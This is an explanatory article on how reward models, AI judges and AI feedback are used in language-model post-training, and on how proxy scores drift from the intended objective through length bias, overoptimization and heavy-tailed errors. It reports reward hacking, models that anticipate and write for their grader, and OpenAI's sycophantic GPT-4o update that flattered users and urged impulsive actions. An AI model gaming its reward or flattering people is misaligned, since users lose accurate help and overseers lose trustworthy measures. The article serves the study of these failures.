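# Reward models, AI judges and self-critique in training, and how they drift from the intended objective

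## What it means to hand evaluation to a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but does little to make it follow instructions, keep to the facts or stop at a sensible length. Developers add those habits in a later stage called post-training, much of which is a loop. The model responds to prompts, something scores the responses, and an update to the model's parameters makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The loop often runs for a thousand rounds or more.

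The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The *evaluator* is whatever scores those outputs. Its score is called the *proxy score* because it stands in for the *outer objective*, which is what the designers want the training to achieve. For some tasks, the proxy score closely matches the outer objective because a program can run a unit test or compare a final number with an answer key. Most requests to a language model have no answer key, so developers usually have another model evaluate the outputs.

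Suppose a developer wants a model that summarizes news articles. The outer objective is a summary that gives a busy reader the main points accurately. The evaluator is a second language model that reads the article and the summary and gives a mark out of ten. It is a decent judge and catches most invented facts and missing points, but of two equally good summaries, it gives the longer one a tenth of a point more. This bias hardly matters for ranking finished summaries, but it may matter more for a policy trained on those marks. The example will recur below.

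### Where the method comes from

The modern form of the loop goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to train simulated robots and players of Atari games on goals that nobody could write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. Having a person score everything the system did would have been "prohibitively expensive", since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to the answers. This network is a *reward model*: it gives each clip a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

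$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

matches the choices people made. (The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess.) The policy trained against the network's scores while people went on comparing new clips. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

The nearest real counterpart to the running example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. But their reward model shared the imagined judge's flaw. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher 62.6%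 of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between the larger feedback-trained model and its imitation-trained equivalent.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the training loop, the regularity is that high marks go with good summaries. The developer observed it in one set of summaries, and training then replaces that set with another.

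### How a score changes the policy

Much of this training starts from a single trade-off. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high score $r$, and it should not move too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the output. The second term is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over outputs the policy writes. It is zero when the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and because it keeps outputs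 similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The penalty slows the policy's exploitation of a flaw in the reward but doesn't remove the incentive. The optimal policy under this trade-off gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two summaries, one long and one short, are equally good and the starting model was equally likely to write either. If the long one gets a length bonus of 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the optimal policy is $e^{2}$, or about seven, times as likely to write it as the short one. A real training run stops short of that optimum but moves towards it.

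Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same trade-off, does without a separate reward model. It needs only pairs of answers to a prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

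where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. An evaluator is still at work, because somebody or something labelled the pairs. If the summary judge did it, the longer summary wins every near-tie, and the label does not record that it won by a tenth of a point.

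Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the scores and compares several attempts at one prompt. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method in 2024. The policy generates a group of answers, the evaluator scores each, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an average answer would be, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek later used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models.

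Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a judge's small preference when the answers are equally good. Suppose the summarizer writes two short and two long summaries of equal quality, and the judge gives the short ones 7.0 and the long ones 7.1. The short summaries get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1, exactly as they would if the scores had been 2 and 9, so the judge's slight preference for length supplies the whole signal. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found the same sensitivity when they applied one length adjustment to stored groups of answers. The adjustment reversed the sign of 11.7% of the advantages when scores were finely graded and 0.3% when scores were reduced to two levels.

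*DeepSeekMath* included the KL penalty, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for mathematical reasoning with tools, leaves it out. That recipe scores answers with a rule-based checker, so there is less need to keep the model near the data on which a learned evaluator was accurate.

### Why developers delegate, and to what

The most obvious reason to hand evaluation to a model is that human labelling is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of paid labelling for a data set of about 65,000 comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each of some 144,000 questions, which makes more than nine million answers to score in a single pass. Training also needs the scores quickly, because each update depends on outputs the policy has just written. An automatic checker would be fast enough, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language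 Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers generally need problems with a known answer, while a learned evaluator can score questions that have none.

Some work is also hard for people to judge, such as a long proof or a summary of a book the labeller has not read. Stiennon and colleagues said this was the setting they most wanted to reach. Delegation is also riskiest here, because a developer who cannot check the output cannot readily check the evaluator either.

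Evaluators differ in how closely they are tied to the policy they score. The most detached is a frozen reward model, which developers train once on comparisons and then use, with its parameters fixed, to give each output a single score. The next most detached is a separate *AI judge*, a language model that receives its criteria in words and often writes a critique before its verdict. Many such judges are *reference-free*, which means they see the question and the answer but have no correct answer to compare it with. Training on preference labels or scores from a model instead of from people is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known early example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a drawback of replacing people with a model, which is that the target becomes one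 model's approximation of human values and the policy inherits that model's blind spots.

The evaluator and the policy are even more closely linked when the policy judges its own answers. The same parameters generate and grade the answers, so updating the policy also changes the grader. Some methods go further and have no model read the answers. They compute the reward from the policy's own behaviour, such as the probability it assigned to its answer or how often its attempts agree. These rewards tend to produce *sharpening*, in which probability concentrates on answers the policy was already likely to give.

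Separating the grader from the policy also has drawbacks. Training the policy doesn't alter a frozen reward model, but the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data. A grader that shares the policy's parameters is at least updated along with the policy.

### Drift and the ways it arises

Wang and colleagues define an output's "proxy gap" as the difference between its true worth and its proxy score. Every evaluator has such gaps, and they would do limited harm if their average size stayed the same. *Drift* means that the gaps grow during training. To detect it, an experimenter needs a *gold evaluator*, a stronger judge or an answer key that stands in for the outer objective and plays no part in the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training failures, describes the pattern in one common case, where the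 policy falls into repetition: the reward stays flat or rises, the KL divergence rises, and a separate held-out judge's scores fall.

Drift differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A drifting policy earns high proxy scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect how well it meets the intended objective. Lambert describes an example in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its widely used GPT-4o model that praised almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. Offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers had reported that it felt off, but no test before release measured flattery.

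In the simplest case, drift begins because **the policy keeps changing while the evaluator stays fixed**. Early in training, the summaries are about fifty words long, and at that length the judge's scores track quality well. The summaries grow longer as training continues. By 200 words, the policy is writing summaries of a kind the developer never tested the judge on, and the scores keep rising even though the summaries serve the busy reader less well. Training past that point is *overoptimization*, and behaviour that raises the score without advancing the outer objective is *reward hacking*. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

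Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to train a language model to answer questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The effect varied by task, with 27% remaining on a dialogue data set and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for being close to a longer target length. On the first task, the resulting model beat its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Language models made those comparisons and may also favour length, so the result is weaker evidence about quality.

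Results with newer reward models are milder and more mixed. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, training lengthened the outputs of two recent models by about a tenth. Judged quality rose (in creative writing, from 16.5 to 48.2 for the smaller model), so some of the extra length was evidently useful. But scores for following instructions fell (from 53.0 to 40.1 for the larger model).

Evaluators can also be biased towards short answers, as *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports of one frozen evaluator. Without a correction for this bias, the policy shortened its answers by 35%. With the correction at full strength, it lengthened them by 34%. The paper concludes that such a bias is harmless when the evaluator's scores are only read, but unsafe when a policy is optimized against them.

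Penalizing long answers, the obvious remedy for a reward that favors them, can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training of a small Llama model. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Neither of these problems occurred without the penalty. Testing the corrected reward on the answers used to correct it would have missed them, because the reward looks unbiased there, while the trained policy writes different answers.

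A second possibility is that **the evaluator, or the data behind it, changes along with the policy**. Suppose the developer notices the judge going stale and trains a new one on recent summaries, labelled by the old judge. The recent summaries are long, so the new judge's training data contains few good short ones, and the labels already favour length. The new judge's preference for length is therefore stronger, the next policy writes even longer summaries, and the next batch of data is even more skewed towards length. This is *self-reinforcement*, a loop in which an evaluator's preference changes the policy or the data, which then strengthens that preference.

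Updating the evaluator can also solve the problem. In the Pong experiment, fresh comparisons during training prevented the odd behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* likewise warned that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy changes, retrained it on the policy's new answers mixed with 10% of older data, and got better results, especially in the first round. These cases differ from the summarizer in the source of the new labels. In Pong the labels came from a program that compared clips by the game's true reward, and in *DeepSeekMath* they depended on whether answers were correct, whereas the imagined developer took them from the same judge whose taste was the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots, and this is most likely where nothing outside the loop can reveal them.

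Finally, **the policy can absorb the evaluator's preferences or learn to anticipate them**. The summarizer may go on to write long emails and code comments, even though no judge ever marked those, or favour long summaries when asked to grade other models' work. Replacing the judge does not remove this preference, because it has become part of the policy. A capable model may also work out from its prompt that an automated judge will mark the summary, recall that such judges give long summaries higher marks, and write a long one. This is *reward-seeking*, choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that it develops from simpler shortcuts as models become more capable.

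One way to test whether a model has learned a general habit of writing long summaries or is adapting to its grader is to tell it that today's grader prefers short ones. If it has only learned the habit, its summaries should stay long, but if it is adapting to the grader, they should get shorter. The test is imperfect, since a model trained to follow instructions might treat the remark as a request for a shorter summary.

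## How optimization exploits the errors of a fixed reward model

Drift is easiest to study when the evaluator is a frozen reward model, because only the policy changes during training. Researchers have measured drift closely in this case, and the mathematics is simple enough to work out which kinds of error do harm.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Labellers say only which of two answers they prefer, and the reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single score at the end of the answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives its training rule from the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier. Dividing the top and bottom of that formula by $e^{r_1}$ leaves

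$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Equal scores therefore predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons, with $y_w$ and $y_l$ the preferred and rejected answers as before. A two-point lead for the preferred answer costs 0.13 and a two-point lead for the rejected answer costs 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly dominate the updates.

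The formula depends only on differences between scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers could therefore shift all the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that the harm in overoptimization comes from errors that differ between answers. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm.

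Such errors are likely on outputs unlike those the labellers compared. Suppose labellers compared summaries of 40 to 80 words and tended to prefer the longer ones. A reward model whose scores level off at 80 words fits these comparisons exactly as well as one whose scores keep rising up to 300 words. During training, the policy soon writes summaries longer than 80 words, where the two models' scores differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that optimization "queries the proxy reward in regions not well constrained by preference data".

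Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't expose these errors, because those comparisons come from the same range as the training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summaries that agreed with labellers nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9% of the time). Yet when the researchers optimized policies hard against a reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences.

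### Why a high score selects for error

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which requires no training. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate, which wins, is usually too high. Similarly, the top-scoring answer is probably good, but the reward model has probably also overrated it.

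Some numbers show how much of the score is luck. Let the quality of the summaries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the score be quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any high score is then quality and half is error. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in the paper discussed below, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}}$$

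when both averages are zero. The best of 100 summaries scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of 1.8, while a perfect judge would have found one of quality 2.5. The best of 1,000 is better still, at 2.3. Errors of this kind waste part of the effort and make the score an overestimate, but more selection always helps.

A rare, large error has a different effect. Suppose one summary in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that adds ten points to its score, regardless of the summary's quality.

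| Summaries to choose from | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with the rare phrase | Quality, with the rare phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

Among ten summaries the phrase hardly ever turns up. Among a thousand it turns up 63% of the time and wins almost whenever it does, usually in a summary of ordinary quality. The score keeps rising while quality falls by more than a third from its level at 100. (With tens of thousands of summaries quality would recover somewhat, because several summaries containing the phrase would then compete on merit.)

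A *heavy-tailed* error has no such upper limit, and the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its level before selection.

They also show that a KL penalty does not guarantee protection against this. A policy can produce answers that score above a huge threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. These answers add about $c$ to its average score however large $t$ is. They increase the KL divergence by roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. If the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the increase in KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$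 grows. The policy can therefore reach an enormous average score while remaining almost identical to the starting model and almost no better than it.

Real reward models don't seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of scores from two open models and found distributions that were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats (units based on natural logarithms) and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They conclude that the declines seen in practice probably come from errors that depend on quality, though they say OpenAI's private reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones.

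In the length example, suppose the reward model's scores keep rising past 80 words, while a reader's interest peaks at 100. Past 100 words, lengthening the answer raises its score but lowers its quality. The error grows because the policy is moving, not by chance. The answers that cause this kind of failure can be very rare before optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with three possible outputs, whose true worth is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes the worst of them only 2% of the time, so the reward looks informative on its ordinary output. But the reward rates that worst output highest, and strong optimization concentrates the model's output on it.

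A reward model's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on high-scoring answers. The optimal policy weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, so mistakes about these answers count exponentially more than mistakes about low-scoring ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect for an idealized reward model that puts some answers in the wrong order. The policy soon came close to the best achievable win rate when the model ranked the best 10% of answers correctly and misranked the rest, but when it reversed the order of the best answers, results were acceptable at small KL divergences and collapsed at larger ones. But the starting model seldom writes excellent answers, so comparisons drawn from its output contain few of them.

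A rise followed by a fall is therefore common but not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues list three other possibilities: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline that later reverses.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the curve with people would require fresh human ratings at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of human raters. This gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and used the gold model only to measure the result.

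The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. To describe the gold curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors bend the curve down. Gao and colleagues attribute the bending mainly to answers outside the reward model's training range.

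Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n. The gain is $d-0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of 1. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Four nats therefore correspond to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly at first. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The formula deserves some trust over this range because the researchers chose it from data up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

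Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

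Larger reward models did better, and the improvement was predictable. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed almost the same and $\beta$ shrank, so a larger reward model improved the policy at about the same initial rate but could withstand more optimization. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models were barely better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

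More surprisingly, policies trained with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores at that divergence were no better. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty can still help by stopping the policy before it passes the peak in gold score, and Lambert calls it the main way to control overoptimization in practice. But a developer who relies on it has to know roughly where the peak is.

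Individual answers don't always follow the averages. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. Most people would not, and the gold model is itself a reward model with its own errors. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, and Gao and colleagues say that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

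Other experiments have found the same pattern with different gold evaluators. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used several reward models to choose among answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the share of correct answers rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve when the reward comes from written marking criteria. The gold-model design has also become a standard way to test remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, used it to test combining several reward models.

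Developers without a gold model can partly check for this exploitation by comparing two reward models. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored the policy with both. A widening gap between the scores reveals errors specific to the reward model used for optimization, but the check misses errors that both models learned from the same group of labellers.

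### How much movement the data supports

The 2022 formulas left a practical question open. More comparisons made for a better reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule connecting the amount of data to the constants. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

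$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The argument treats optimization as a choice among random draws. Moving $K$ nats from the starting model is roughly like taking the best of $e^{K}$ answers. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so movement alone limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limits the gain, because a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those answers that suit the prompt. If a fraction $p$ of them do, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

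To keep the two limits in balance, $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget underuses the data, and a larger one mostly lets the policy exploit errors. Since $\log 10$ is about 2.3, ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, this means that ten times the data justifies choosing among about ten times as many answers. Quality grows much more slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

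To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each one on 128 new prompts, using 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The law also held reasonably well when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

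That is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest model, too close to the square root's result to distinguish the two, although the square root fit significantly better for the two larger models when labels were free of noise. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered just two prompts and the largest a thousand, and the measured gains may come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons. The fits concern the height of the peak, while the rule for setting $K$ rests on the theory, and nobody has measured the theory's $p$. The experiments optimized using best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human labels to future work.

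### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users. The update shows what can happen when the labels themselves are a poor guide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's training combined several weighted reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy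 in check". Users sometimes reward agreement, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. Memory made it worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

When training uses a weighted sum of rewards, a policy can raise its total by increasing whichever signal is easiest to improve, even if another gets slightly worse. Lambert suspects this happened, since agreeing with people is easier than being right more often. OpenAI's account does not include weights or scores that would confirm or refute this.

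This case differs from the gold-model experiments, where the proxy failed to reproduce the gold model's labels. The thumbs-up ratings may have recorded quite accurately what users enjoyed at that moment, and the fault lay in treating this as what was good for them. A larger reward model trained on more ratings would have predicted approval better without correcting that fault.

This also helps to explain why the tests missed the problem. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and aspects of chat and personality, but not sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users measured their reactions through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Much of that was the same kind of feedback that the new reward was built on, so a model trained to win approval naturally passed. The expert testers' unease was a more independent warning, though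 some of them were more concerned about the model's tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

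## How AI feedback replaces human preference labels

A reward model fits the comparisons it receives, whether people or another model made them. Gao and colleagues used a model as the labeller to make an experiment affordable, and developers do the same when they train with AI feedback. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer 1 with the probability that a model does. The rest of the training can stay the same. The effect of the change depends on how far the two probabilities differ and how optimization then acts on the difference.

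### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss anything sensitive because the crowdworkers whose labels it was trained on had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that declined harmful requests and explained why, and they wanted to train it without any human labels about harm.

The researchers began with a model that had been trained on human labels only to be helpful, so it complied with almost any request. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had generated the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.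 Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it produces a refusal that cites those reasons. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round followed one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random. The researchers wrote the principles. They also wrote worked examples, because the model sometimes produced a critique when asked for a revision.

They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well.

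In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, sees the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one of sixteen principles for comparing them. One of these asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and to "B", and scale them to add up to one. The probability $p$ of "A" becomes the label. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) learns from it by minimizing

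$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

With $p=1$ this is the usual loss for human comparisons. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest at $r_A-r_B=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a near-tie produces only a small gap between the scores. If the summary judge prefers the longer of two equally good summaries by 52% to 48%, the gap is 0.08. If the label were simply "A wins" ($p=1$), training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

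The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then assigned nearly all the probability to the answer its reasoning favored, and policies trained on these labels wrote more extreme responses. Limiting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. With labels in that range, the formula gives a target score gap of at most 0.41 for any pair.

The final preference model was trained on the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the policy was then trained against its scores as usual. People still supplied the principles, the worked examples, some of the prompts and every judgment of helpfulness, but an AI model now decided which of two answers was less harmful.

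Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the comparison changed the labeling standard as well as the source of the labels. The crowdworkers judging the models had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question, while the human labels used in training came from an earlier period when workers rewarded evasion. The result is therefore good evidence that a written principle can introduce a new instruction into training, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

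Training too much against the preference model made some policies harsh and led others to add the same reassurance to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy said no and then told the questioner that they were valued. Bai and colleagues identified this as an example of Goodhart's law. They knew to address it only because they had read the outputs, and they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

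### Comparing AI labels with human ones

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the more controlled comparison. They ran the same training twice on the same pairs of answers, once with the original human labels and once with labels from PaLM 2 Large, then the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. The policies and reward models were all trained from the smallest model in that family. The labelling model wrote an explanation before choosing, and it saw each pair in both orders because the order affected its choice. People then ranked the trained policies' answers, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named, before and after a statistical adjustment for answer length.

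| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On a third task, people judged whether answers to risky prompts were harmless. They judged 88% of answers harmless for the policy trained on AI feedback, compared with 76% for the one trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting model. On another data set of human preferences, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the researchers adjusted for length.

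The AI labels were only moderately accurate. The summarization reward model trained on them predicted human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, but the policies trained with the two reward models performed about equally well. A simpler labelling prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse policy. Here too, accuracy on stored comparisons only roughly predicted training results.

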